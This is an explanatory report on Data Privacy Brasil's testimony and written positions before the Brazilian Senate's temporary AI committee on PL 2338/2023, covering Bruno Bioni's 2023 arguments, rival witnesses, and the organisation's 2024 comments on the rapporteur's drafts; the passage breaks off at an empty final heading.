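# Data Privacy Brasil's testimony to the Brazilian Senate's temporary committee on artificial intelligence (CTIA)

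## What was the committee, and who from Data Privacy Brasil spoke to it?

Data Privacy Brasil is a Brazilian research and advocacy organisation that works on data protection and digital rights. Bruno Bioni is its founding director and Rafael Zanatta its co-director. *3ª Reunião da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital* (Senado Federal, 2023), the Senate's transcript of an August 2023 hearing, lists Bioni as a professor at the Escola Superior de Propaganda e Marketing, a private college, and as a member of the council that advises Brazil's data protection authority. The organisation also studies lawmaking. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) sorted the speakers at the lower house's AI hearings by sector and looked for themes that had not come up in the Senate's debate.

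On 17 October 2023 Bioni testified to the Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (CTIA), the temporary Senate committee preparing Brazil's AI law. As far as the record shows, this was the only time anyone from Data Privacy Brasil spoke at the committee's hearings.

### How the bill came about

The bill developed from an earlier one, PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill), which Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. PL 21/2020 set out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and using AI. The Chamber held hearings on it, amended and approved it, and sent it to the Senate. In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills on the same subject. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de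 Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, wrote its report, and Bioni was a member. In May 2023 Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023.

Mendes explained PL 2338/2023, the newer of the two bills, to the CTIA on 17 October 2023, at the hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). The bill gives rights to people affected by AI systems, imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and puts a coordinating authority over sector regulators. Juliano Maranhão, another of the jurists, summarised the dispute that followed. Supporters of PL 21/2020 thought the new bill was so detailed that its governance rules could hold back investment. Supporters of PL 2338/2023 answered that a law made only of general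 principles gives investors no legal certainty.

A third jurist, Fabricio da Mota Alves, said the two bills were stages of one process rather than rivals, because the commission had worked from the Chamber's text and improved it. That is a fair account of the history, but it understates how much the jurists added. Opponents kept attacking those additions. In September 2024, Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington, was still asking the committee to delete the articles on individual rights.

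The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023, on Pacheco's initiative, according to Senator Eduardo Gomes's report of June 2024. The committee had at most 120 days to examine the bills related to the jurists' final report and any new bills on AI, but it took almost sixteen months. Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* lists 13 full members and 13 alternates, with Carlos Viana as president and Marcos Pontes as vice-president. Gomes was the rapporteur, who writes the committee's report and proposes its text.

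### Which text a speaker could have had in hand

The text was still changing when Bioni spoke in October. Senator Gomes published his own first draft six months later, so Bioni could not have been judging that draft.

| Date | Event | Text under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October to 1 November 2023 | Ten hearings (5th to 14th meetings) | PL 2338/2023 as Pacheco introduced it |
| 24 April 2024 | Senator Gomes publishes a preliminary text | His first draft |
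| June 2024 | He presents his report | A substitute, meaning a full redraft of the bill |
| 1 to 3 July 2024 | Three hearings (17th to 19th meetings) | The June substitute |
| 4 September 2024 | One hearing (22nd meeting), on self-regulation | His latest report |
| 28 November 2024 | He presents a new version | The revised substitute |
| December 2024 | The committee votes, then the full Senate | The revised substitute, with late changes |

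Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terca* dates the rapporteur's favourable report to June but doesn't give a day. At the hearing in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Paula Guedes, a researcher speaking for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, said that the text came out on 18 June.

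On 3 July 2024, in Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana announced the committee's twelfth and last public hearing. But by the meeting numbers it was the thirteenth, and the committee held another in September.

The committee first planned the vote for July 2024, but Viana postponed it, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. The committee then set it for 3 December. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* reports that senators from both the government and the opposition objected to two points in the report. The rapporteur gave them 48 hours to respond, which moved the vote to 5 December.

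### The attendance record

Bioni spoke by video, third of five speakers, and had ten minutes. The hearing was about the final report of the commission of jurists, and all five speakers had sat on that commission. The chair introduced Bioni as founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, so the speech can fairly be called the organisation's testimony. But the senators had gathered the bill's drafters to explain their work, and when Bioni urged them to take PL 2338/2023 as their starting point, he was defending a text he had helped to write.

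*A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil*, a 2026 master's dissertation by Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes at the University of Brasília, lists 104 people who spoke across 14 committee meetings. Bioni is number 18 and the only person listed from Data Privacy Brasil. Zanatta is not on the list.

The Senate's records support this. All 24 guests they name for 17 October 2023, 2 July 2024 and 3 July 2024 also appear in the dissertation. However, the dissertation omits all five guests of 4 September 2024, although Ana Luíza Gomes counts that meeting among her fourteen. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), list those five guests, none of them from Data Privacy Brasil: a lawyer from the National Confederation of Industry, the director of a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, a law lecturer, a privacy specialist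 from a Washington policy centre, and Lang.

The dissertation's list seems to omit one whole meeting, which is less worrying than scattered omissions would be. For the other ten hearings (the 6th to 14th meetings and the 17th), the dissertation is the only evidence that Zanatta and his colleagues did not appear. The evidence that they appeared only once is good, but slightly weaker than a complete check against official guest lists would provide.

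Zanatta did speak to the Senate about AI regulation, but earlier and to a different body, the commission of jurists. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists him on a panel on 13 May 2022, representing Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa, the organisation's research association. The panel discussed how a regulator should enforce an AI law and whether Brazil needed a dedicated regulator. The minutes appear to record who attended, since they list the colleague who stood in for an invited Ministry of Economy official. Bioni attended the same day as a member of the commission.

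The two appearances are easy to confuse. Zanatta spoke at the fifth meeting of the jurists' commission and Bioni at the fifth meeting of the CTIA. The jurist who opened the 2022 session also called his commission a "Comissão Temporária Interna", the same words that begin the CTIA's name.

Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes also represented Data Privacy Brasil in 2022, two weeks before Zanatta, on a panel about degrees of risk, unacceptable risks and the precautionary principle, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission that drafted the bill therefore heard two witnesses from the organisation and had one of its directors as a member, while the committee that revised the bill heard one witness from the organisation.

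Two further appearances were before another body, the Senate's permanent Committee on Communication and Digital Law. On 16 August 2023, the day after the Senate created the CTIA, Bioni was a guest at the committee's hearing on the fifth anniversary of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law. Senator Gomes chaired that session too, so it is also easy to mistake for a CTIA hearing. On 14 May 2024, Carla Rodrigues, a coordinator at Data Privacy Brasil, was among the guests in Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital* (2024). The rapporteur's preliminary AI text had come out three weeks earlier, but the hearing concerned PL 2628/2022, a bill to protect children and adolescents online.

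### Whom the committee heard

Ana Luíza Gomes studied how the debate was structured and who took part. She watched the recordings and classified each speaker by post, organisation and sector. She then ran the transcripts, about 1.45 million characters, through IRaMuTeQ, a free program for the statistical analysis of texts. The program cuts a text into segments of roughly 40 words and repeatedly divides them into groups that share a vocabulary. A chi-squared test identifies the words most typical of each group.

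Five groups emerged. The largest, with 35.5% of the material, was about innovation and Brazil's place in the world, with words such as "technology", "global" and "startups". The second, with 33.1%, was about governance and risk. The other three made up the remaining 31.4% and consisted of parliamentary courtesies, official formulas and colloquial explanation. She reads the two largest groups as the central controversy, between promoting AI and protecting people from it. The method suits that purpose, but it cannot show whose argument influenced the rapporteur, because it measures only the words people used.

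By her count, 89 of the 104 speakers were outside guests, and most of the others were members of Congress. Twenty-eight speakers (26.9%) were women. Only five (4.8%) represented what she calls non-hegemonic groups, meaning Indigenous people, Black people, workers and artists. She concludes that a technical and institutional elite dominated the hearings and that the resulting governance lacks democratic legitimacy.

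Including the five missing guests from September, two of whom were women, would raise the share of women only slightly, to 27.5%. The 4.8% figure is less certain. Her own list includes two singers, the heads of a dubbing association and a children's authors' association, a lawyer for a trade union federation and the president of an Indigenous institute. Those six people would make up more than 4.8%, so she must have put at least one of them in another category. A broader count would still give these groups a small share.

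Her label "civil society" calls for more caution, because the 43 speakers it covers (41.3%) include Bioni as well as the representatives of the banking federation, the São Paulo industrial federation and the telecoms companies' association. Her separate breakdown by sector, with 49 speakers from the public sector, 29 from the non-profit sector and 26 from the private sector, is more useful for placing a group like Data Privacy Brasil.

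She also finds that the range of speakers widened over time. Meetings averaged 2.0 categories of speaker between 17 and 24 October 2023, 2.8 in the following week and 3.25 in 2024. She describes the first period as a technical oligarchy, in which a small circle of specialists and officials set the terms of the debate. Bioni's hearing, which opened that period, fits her description well because its panel was made up entirely of the bill's drafters.

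Viana, one of the committee's leaders, said on 3 July 2024 that it had turned no speaker away and had accepted every name that people suggested later. The day before, Guedes had thanked Senator Alessandro Vieira for the request that added names to the July hearings, and Viana and Pontes for making room for civil society. These accounts are compatible, because the committee may have refused nobody even though a senator had to request the additions. People could also reach the rapporteur, Senator Gomes, outside the hearings. He told the July audience that his office would take proposals from anyone, including draft wording. Data Privacy Brasil set out its views on his texts in public statements during 2024.

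## What did Bruno Bioni argue in October 2023?

Bioni argued that an AI law must spell out rights and duties, and that the Senate should build on PL 2338/2023 because that bill already did so. The whole panel had helped draft the bill, so no speaker was there to oppose it. Senator Pontes, who later proposed a much shorter law, opened the hearing but left for another appointment before Bioni spoke, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. The best objections to Bioni's arguments therefore come mostly from other hearings, including one held almost a year later on a revised text.

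Bioni began with the benefits and harms AI was already producing. Farmers were using it for precision agriculture and doctors for more accurate diagnoses, but police had also made unlawful arrests through facial recognition, and generative AI was amplifying disinformation. Mendes had just told the senators about a survey by Pablo Nunes that found 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial monitoring were Black.

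### Why principles need procedures

Some critics of the bill wanted a law of general principles. Bioni replied that a law of principles can also contain procedures, because people need them to apply the principles. For example, he said, writing non-discrimination into law would achieve nothing without rights to explanation and transparency, or without algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of a system's risks to people's rights.

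The bill's text shows what he meant. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) lists twelve principles, including non-discrimination and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and follows them with procedures. A job applicant might suspect that a screening program rejected her because of her race. If she had only a principle to rely on, she would have to argue discrimination without knowing how the program had ranked her. Article 8 lets her ask which criteria and data the system used, where the data came from, what the main factors were and how much the system contributed to the decision. The company must answer free of charge and in language she can understand, within fifteen days, a deadline that can be extended once.

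An impact assessment happens earlier and doesn't depend on anyone complaining. A qualified team with functional independence identifies the foreseeable risks, tests for discriminatory effects, records the measures against them and keeps monitoring the system. The company then publishes the conclusions, except for trade secrets. But article 22 requires an impact assessment only for high-risk systems, so Bioni's example fully applies only to those. For other systems, the bill relies on a simpler preliminary assessment by the supplier and on the rights of the people affected.

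Luis Fernando Prado, a law lecturer who was a guest of the committee in September 2024, doubted that companies could provide the explanations. According to Senado Federal's *22ª reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he called explainability an open-ended legal concept that the draft then under discussion did not define. Engineers had told him that if they could explain everything a system did, they would have written ordinary code instead of using AI. He preferred clear, checkable transparency requirements.

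His objection is serious for the "main factors" behind a decision, which can be hard to extract from a complex model, but weaker for the rest of article 8. A company can state what data it used, how far a human took part and how to contest the result, even if nobody can trace the model's internal calculations. Prado also opposed publishing the conclusions of impact assessments, since attackers could use them to find a system's weaknesses. The 2023 bill's article on publishing these conclusions protected trade secrets but made no similar exception for security.

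Bioni also said that people in the European Union, UNESCO and the OECD broadly agreed that AI needed regulation and that the rules should at least set out procedures for rights and duties. But nine days later, Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, a Brazilian institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, told the committee that she thought no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI, according to Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Bioni's argument was stronger on principles than on procedures, because the UNESCO and OECD texts that his colleagues cited are a recommendation and a set of guidelines, and neither gives individuals rights they can enforce in court.

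### Combining risk levels with rights

A law can regulate AI by risk, with heavier duties for more dangerous uses, or by rights, with guarantees for everyone a system affects. Bioni called combining the two a difficult equation but thought the bill had at least sketched a solution.

Bioni considered some risks non-negotiable because they threaten rights essential to the social contract, and he mentioned cognitive manipulation and the addiction of children and adolescents. Article 14 of the bill prohibits three kinds of system as excessive risks: subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability to the same end, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state. The article doesn't list addiction, so it would ban an addictive app for children only if the app exploited their age to make them act against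 their health or safety, or against the foundations of the law.

Bioni said the duty of care for other uses should depend on context. A program that filters and assesses CVs can affect a person's access to work, while the same technology, sometimes trained with the same technical parameters, might only run a website chatbot. The bill likewise classifies purposes instead of techniques. Article 17 lists recruitment and candidate screening as high risk but does not list simple website chatbots.

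Mattiuzzo accepted risk-based regulation but thought the bill's chapter on rights was disconnected from it. She said the bill gave affected people the same rights whatever a system's risk level and offered no guidance on adapting those rights to different degrees of risk. A comparison of the articles shows that her criticism is partly right.

| Right in PL 2338/2023 as introduced | Who could use it |
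|---|---|
| Information before using a system (art. 7) | Anyone the system affects |
| Explanation of an output (art. 8) | Anyone the system affects |
| Contesting an output and asking for its review (art. 9) | People who face relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests |
| Human intervention or review (art. 10) | The same people, unless human review is provably impossible |
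| A human making the final decision (art. 11) | People who face an impact that is hard or impossible to reverse, or a risk to life or physical integrity |
| Fair and equal treatment (art. 12) | Anyone the system affects |

So the rights do vary, but by the effect on the person rather than the system's risk category. The rejected job applicant could demand a human review, whereas someone who got a poor answer from a shop's chatbot normally could not. Mattiuzzo's point does hold for explanations, because article 8 covers any "decision, prediction or recommendation". Read literally, it would let a viewer make a streaming service explain within fifteen days why it had suggested a film. Bioni didn't discuss that burden. The drafters could have removed it by applying the threshold already in articles 9 and 10 to article 8.

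Mattiuzzo supported her criticism with an example of a coincidental correlation. Between 1999 and 2009, the number of people who drowned after falling into a swimming pool closely tracked the number of films featuring Nicolas Cage. A person can easily recognize this as a coincidence, but a system trained to find patterns may rely on such correlations and exclude people because of them. The example arguably supports Bioni's position, because nobody can list these correlations in advance and someone therefore has to be able to question them afterwards. Article 9 expressly lets people contest inferences based on statistically unreliable methods.

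Courtney Lang of the ITI, a Washington trade association, went further in September 2024. Commenting on the rapporteur's mid-2024 draft, which had renumbered the articles, she asked the committee to delete articles 5 and 6, on individual rights, and to protect people through article 18, which placed duties on the developers of high-risk systems. She argued that the rights articles implied significant dangers to human rights throughout a system's life, when the danger usually arises at the point of use. She added that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour some of the rights. She gave no example, but a company can hardly check, for instance, whether its hiring tool disadvantages Black applicants without knowing which applicants are Black.

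Bioni agreed with Lang that context matters, as his comparison of the CV program with the chatbot shows. They differed over who should be able to enforce the law. If the law only imposes duties on developers, a rejected applicant depends largely on a regulator taking up her case. Under PL 2338/2023, she could go to an administrative body or a court herself, alone or in a collective action. Lang's proposal would have made compliance simpler and cheaper by removing that option, and Lang did not explain what would replace it.

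She was more persuasive on the breadth of the high-risk category. She wanted an exemption, modelled on the EU's AI Act, for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The 2023 bill's article on high-risk uses had no such exemption, so a tool that only sorted job applications by date of arrival could have counted as recruitment software and required a full impact assessment.

### Who could change the risk list

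Pontes had warned at the start of the hearing that a very restrictive law could be out of date the day after it was published. Bioni replied that the bill did not rigidly define excessive or high risk. Unlike the competing proposals, he said, it expressly allowed for reclassification, and business, civil society and academia would have to be involved in that process. He thought this would keep the regulator from becoming a monopolist that a single interest could easily capture.

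He described the mechanism a little more favourably than the bill's text supports. Article 18 leaves changes to the list to the competent authority, which must base them on at least one of nine criteria, such as the number of people affected, harm to a vulnerable group or damage that is hard to reverse. Before changing the list, the authority must consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. Business groups, NGOs and academics could speak at that stage, but the article doesn't name them or give them a vote. It also refers to identifying new cases, which suggests that the list is meant to grow, and it has no explicit procedure for removing a use that experience has shown to be safe.

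Pontes's alternative was Amendment 1, a complete replacement text. According to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), which contains Gomes's June report, the amendment had 22 articles, compared with 45 in PL 2338/2023. It assessed risk by probability and negative impact, and had no fixed list of dangerous uses. Pontes said in September 2024 that he took the method from civil aviation. A table would score probability and impact from 1 to 5 and list contributing factors in columns. A commission of regulators, civil society, academics, companies and scientists would revise the table periodically.

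On participation, Pontes's plan came closer to Bioni's description than the bill did, because it gave the outside groups seats on the body that made the revisions. The scoring could also distinguish a trivial recruitment tool from a consequential one, which a list of purposes cannot do. Pontes said the table would make determining risk more objective, but a score of 2 or 4 for the likelihood of unfair rejection would often be a guess. Aviation regulators can estimate probabilities from decades of accident reports, while a company launching a new CV filter has no such record, and victims of discrimination often never learn that it happened. Gomes took up only the amendment's principles.

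Senator Viana, the committee's president, proposed removing the mechanism altogether. His Amendment 2 would have deleted article 18, so Congress would have had to pass a new law whenever the list needed changing. Gomes rejected the amendment because new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. This is essentially Bioni's argument, although Gomes's report does not attribute it to him.

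### A coordinating authority and sector regulators

Bioni argued that one body with a broad view of AI should set minimum standards for every sector, including basic duties to provide information. Sectoral regulators would then build on those standards according to their own needs. PL 21/2020, by contrast, left regulation to the sectoral bodies alone. Bioni also warned the senators against believing that a coordinating authority would compete with decentralised regulation, which he called a trap.

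Suppose a bank and a hospital both use AI to decide which people to serve first. Without a common minimum, the bank's customers might have a right to an explanation and the hospital's patients none, because only the bank's regulator had acted. A common minimum would give both groups that right, and the health regulator could add clinical testing on top.

Pontes said the electoral court could deal with AI in elections, the telecoms regulator Anatel with AI in telecommunications and the health regulator Anvisa with AI in health, and he saw no reason to put all of that into one law. Yet his own amendment provided for a competent authority and added a national AI council. The two men largely agreed that a central body should exist but disagreed about how much it should prescribe.

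Bioni did not address the harder question of whose rule would prevail if the authority and sector regulators disagreed. Articles 33 and 34 of the bill made the authority the central body for applying the law and required it to coordinate with those regulators through a permanent forum, but did not settle that question. The bill also left the choice of authority to the executive.

His one specific suggestion for improving the bill was that the senators define this future regulator's accountability duties more clearly, which he said would benefit companies as much as civil society. The bill already required annual activity reports, as well as public consultations and hearings before new regulations. Bioni didn't say which duties were missing or propose any wording.

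### PL 2338/2023 as the starting point

Bioni cited the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 data protection law, as a precedent. He recalled that debate on data protection had stalled until people more or less agreed to work from the bill that the executive had sent to Congress, which gave companies, civil society and academics one text to refine. The resulting law was imprecise in places, but it ended the deadlock. He thought AI regulation had reached the same turning point and that PL 2338/2023 had to be the base, because it continued the debate begun in the Chamber and matched what other countries were discussing.

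The argument makes practical sense, and Gomes later did build his substitute on PL 2338/2023. But starting from that bill also put the burden on its critics to justify each deletion, whereas the jurists would have had to justify each addition if PL 21/2020 had been the base.

Business groups thought the Senate was moving too fast. Their open letter, *Carta Aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023), pointed out that the jurists had delivered their report in December 2022, only a month after Brazilians first gained access to a generative AI platform. This is a fair criticism of the draft, because the bill mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to make their suppliers include the intended uses in the preliminary assessment. The timing is less clearly a reason to reject the bill as a starting point, since PL 21/2020 was even older.

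Ronaldo Lemos, director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, drew the opposite lesson from a different precedent, the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which he had helped create. He told the committee in September 2024 that its drafters had not copied it from anywhere. In his view, the AI bill reproduced the European model and had involved far fewer people. He cited Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the EU law and had advised against copying it when he visited Brazil. Both precedents became law, although one was developed in line with foreign debates and the other within Brazil, so they don't show how closely Brazil should follow Europe on AI.

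### Trust, innovation and investment

Bioni ended with what he called his main message: regulation is not opposed to innovation. He said innovation is a marathon, not a 100-metre sprint. He argued that without minimum guarantees, people would lose trust in AI and in economic exchanges generally, and would adopt AI more slowly. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank that fears liability for a system it can't inspect, but Bioni offered no evidence for it. The afternoon's only growth forecast came from Thiago Sombra, the last speaker, who cited a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian research institution, estimating that AI could add up to 6.5% to Brazil's GDP by 2035. That forecast doesn't support Bioni's claim because it concerns the use of AI, not the effect of regulating it.

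Juliano Maranhão, who was on Bioni's side and spoke next, replied that neither PL 21/2020 nor PL 2338/2023 had specific rules to overcome the institutional obstacles to investment in innovation. He said the problem had become more urgent with foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt to their own purposes. Developing a major one cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Brazil had to decide whether to build such models or only apply other people's. He thought Brazil could lead in models for Portuguese.

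Maranhão proposed more flexible public procurement, so that the state could buy tailored AI systems instead of building them in-house. He also wanted to direct the national science and technology fund towards computing capacity, datasets and training for specialists, and to make it easier for industry to finance research at public universities, as in Germany. He suggested expanding the bill's rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. He admitted that the jurists had discussed such measures and left them out.

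None of this contradicts Bioni, because trust affects whether people will use AI, while Maranhão was concerned with whether anyone in Brazil would have the money and computers to make it. But it shows that Bioni's closing message was incomplete, because a law can avoid harming innovation and still do little to help it. Lemos made the same complaint in 2024, when he compared the bill to a football team made up only of defenders. Mattiuzzo had a related worry. She said Canada, South Korea, the United States and the EU had all worked on national AI strategies before or alongside their legal debates, whereas Brazil's strategy still needed a lot of practical detail.

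Two years after Bioni's speech, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) maintained his position that fundamental rights are compatible with support for science and innovation. Its contribution on the AI bill also returned to procedures for algorithmic impact assessments.

### Gomes's request for specific proposals

Senator Gomes, who was chairing by then, responded right after Bioni finished but did not address any of his arguments. He said that, after 23 years in politics, he was worried about how the debate was going. The jurists' report had drawn many warnings and remarks, but they had led to nothing because nobody had told him which point needed changing. A few days earlier, he had spent five minutes with someone who objected to part of the report but could not say what the solution was. He said comments so far had been very general, and the committee was heading for a vote.

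Gomes's complaint was about the report's critics, not Bioni, though he said he was not criticising anyone. He asked the jurists to follow the remaining hearings and to pass any specific requests they received to the committee's secretariat. But his complaint also applies to Bioni's speech. Bioni had defended the bill's design at length and proposed only one change, without wording that a rapporteur could insert. Maranhão responded by saying he would concentrate on one specific subject.

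Pontes had promised questions and debate after the presentations. When the last speaker finished, Gomes asked whether anyone wanted to comment. Nobody did, so he closed the meeting, which had lasted 69 minutes.

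## What did Data Privacy Brasil ask of the rapporteur's drafts in 2024?

Data Privacy Brasil commented on Senator Gomes's drafts at least twice in 2024, in a speech to the full Senate on 11 June and in a public note on 3 December. In June its co-director, Rafael Zanatta, asked senators to reopen debate on a moratorium on facial recognition and to examine children's data and the labour behind AI more closely. By December the organisation was mainly defending the draft. It regretted that workers had lost protections, and it opposed three further changes that it said industry was pressing for. Its directors may have said more in articles or interviews that year. It is also unclear whether the organisation answered the public consultation that Gomes opened in April.

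### The consultation of April and May

Gomes's office took comments on his preliminary text from 24 April to 8 May. ITS Rio, the institute Ronaldo Lemos directs, said in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) that the short deadline had limited it to a few points. On 17 May the institute publicly asked the Senate to release everything it had received. According to ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024), the Senate had received more than 2,000 pages and had not yet published them, whereas the commission of jurists had put all 102 contributions it received online.

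The Senate extended the deadline to 22 May. On 21 May, Senator Viana told a seminar on data and AI in Mercosul, the South American trade bloc, that the committee was still analysing the contributions (Senado Federal, *Representação Brasileira no Parlamento do Mercosul*, 2024). It is unclear whether the Senate published the contributions.

Some participants posted their submissions themselves, including the consumer association Idec (2024) and the data protection authority (ANPD's *PL 2338*, 2024). No such document from Data Privacy Brasil has been found, though it may have sent one that is among the unpublished pages. It later published a submission on the bill, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), but that went to the lower house.

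Data Privacy Brasil was also represented indirectly through Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), which sent Gomes a joint letter on 9 May with several criminal justice groups and the campaign #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"). Data Privacy Brasil confirmed in its December note that it belonged to the coalition. But the letter's opening names the coalition as a whole, not its members, so it is weak evidence of what Data Privacy Brasil itself wanted.

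### Zanatta's speech to the full Senate

Zanatta spoke by video on 11 June, in the debate transcribed in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024). Viana chaired the debate, but it was a session of the whole Senate, not a CTIA hearing. Gomes had published a new draft on 7 June. Paula Guedes later dated the text under discussion in July to 18 June, so Zanatta was probably commenting on an earlier version. Gomes expected the committee to vote on 12 June, so the July vote that Viana postponed was not the first to be delayed.

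Bioni did not speak, but Gomes thanked him as one of the people who had helped with the work, and João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policy, called him a key collaborator. Zanatta was therefore assessing a text that Bioni, his organisation's founding director, had helped with, and most of his speech was praise.

He said the draft reflected proposals the organisation had made over the years, including risk-based regulation and, in 2022, "polycentric" regulation, in which several bodies share the work of regulating. He saw polycentric regulation in the SIA, the proposed system joining a coordinating authority with the regulators of each sector. He also welcomed the ban on autonomous weapons. The coalition had objected when Gomes's previous draft left room for them.

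Zanatta requested a change to only one specific provision, article 13, item VII. He asked the senators to resume discussion of a moratorium on facial recognition and to amend the item accordingly. Gomes had told the same session that his text relaxed the rules for public security and criminal justice because other laws already authorised the technology there. Zanatta replied that the Constitution commits Brazil to reducing the oppression of vulnerable groups, and that social science research had shown how facial recognition affects them. He did not say how long a moratorium should last or what would end it.

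Later in the session, Pablo Nunes, whose project monitors the technology, testified that the project had recorded 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil, most of them of Black people. He added that robberies and thefts in Copacabana had risen in 2019 while the cameras were in use. The detentions are real harms, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of people the systems flagged. The Copacabana figure is weaker evidence because crime could have risen for other reasons.

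Senator Pontes accepted that facial recognition systems made more mistakes with Black people and said it would be very bad to incriminate anyone on that basis alone. But he expected the technology to improve and wanted a risk classification that could change quickly. A moratorium could satisfy him if the law stated how accurate the systems had to become, but it would not satisfy Nunes, who also argued that facial recognition does not reduce crime and takes money from basic services.

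Zanatta called it crucial to keep and develop the right to non-discrimination in article 5, item IV, including the correction of indirect bias. Indirect bias arises when a neutral-looking criterion, such as a postcode, puts one group at a disadvantage. Zanatta did not mention credit scoring, which would have been an obvious test of that right. Marcos Barbosa Pinto of the finance ministry had just praised Gomes for leaving credit analysis off the high-risk list, and Estela Aranha, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, later asked for lenders to be required to carry out discrimination assessments.

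He raised two further concerns without proposing any wording:

- **Children.** Television news had reported the day before that children's images were ending up in the datasets used to train generative AI. He asked Congress to watch this closely.
- **Labour.** AI depends on people who label data, moderate content and supervise the training of models, often through outsourcing. He wanted the law to take a firmer position on the dignity of that work.

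He also hoped the panel of experts proposed in the draft would advise the SIA and connect with similar panels under discussion at the UN. He did not say which body should coordinate the SIA, and he did not discuss algorithmic impact assessments or recommendation systems.

Zanatta spoke about AI policy again at a seminar in September. The slides, *Infraestruturas Públicas Digitais e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Zanatta, 2024), cover shared data, computing capacity and other public digital infrastructure, and contain no request about Gomes's drafts.

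### The note of 3 December

Data Privacy Brasil stated its position most clearly on the day the committee was due to vote, when its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) declared support for the text Gomes had released on 28 November. The organisation thought the text was an attempt to balance innovation and fundamental rights, and that it kept the risk-based approach.

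The organisation gave its support but regretted what it saw as setbacks for workers' fundamental rights and for the "protection in the face of automation" in article 7, item XXVII, of the Constitution. That clause leaves the details to ordinary legislation, so it has little practical effect until Congress writes them.

The note doesn't list what workers had lost. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers from another advocacy group, wrote in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato that the new text had removed most of the rules in article 58, including measures to reduce the risk of mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions affecting workers. They said the National Confederation of Industry had pressed to remove worker protections.

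Marcelo Almeida of ABES, the software companies' association, had argued against such protections in June. He preferred incentives for technology, and he cited a 2023 International Labour Organization study to support his view that AI would improve some tasks instead of replacing jobs. If he is right, rules on mass dismissals matter less. But his argument doesn't apply to human review, because a delivery driver whose app blocks his account needs someone to check that decision even if the total number of jobs is rising.

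Data Privacy Brasil then warned that powerful parts of industry, both traditional manufacturers and Big Tech, were trying to weaken the text in three places.

The first was the chapter on copyright, articles 62 to 65, which Data Privacy Brasil said opponents wanted to delete. It argued that the chapter guaranteed the personality rights of creators whose content AI systems mine or train on. These rights protect a person's identity and connection to their own work. In June, Gomes had presented copyright mainly as a question of fair payment. Zanatta had not raised it in his speech.

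Second, the organisation objected to a proposal to exempt various stages of development and prototyping from basic commitments to assess a system's impact. In its note, it calls this "widening" the law's scope, but the exemption would narrow it. A company building a recruitment tool, for example, could choose its data and train the model before it had to assess whether the tool disadvantaged Black applicants. By then a fault would be more expensive to correct. Companies could reasonably reply that, without the exemption, a firm that tries ten prototypes and releases only one would have to document them all. The organisation did not say how much assessment it would require at these stages.

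The third was article 14, item VIII, on algorithms that select and manage content to hold people's attention and keep them online. Article 14 lists high-risk systems, so deleting the item would have exempted these recommendation systems from the stricter duties unless the regulator later added them to the list. When the organisation wrote of harmful recommendations, it had in mind cases like a video app that learns which clip will keep a teenager watching. Bioni had raised the same worry about children in 2023.

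The organisation closed by asking the Senate to act in the public interest and resist private pressure. It also argued that respect for fundamental rights could attract investment, but offered no evidence for that. The note links to the organisation's project "IA com Direitos" ("AI with Rights") and to a coalition statement of 29 November, where it had developed its position.

Valente and Martins were less satisfied with the same text. They said it had considerably widened the exceptions by allowing lighter duties for projects that promote innovation or serve the public interest. Data Privacy Brasil's note does not mention those exceptions. The organization concentrated on keeping the protections that remained, which made sense on the day of a vote but gave senators little reason to restore the ones workers had lost.

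### What business wanted instead

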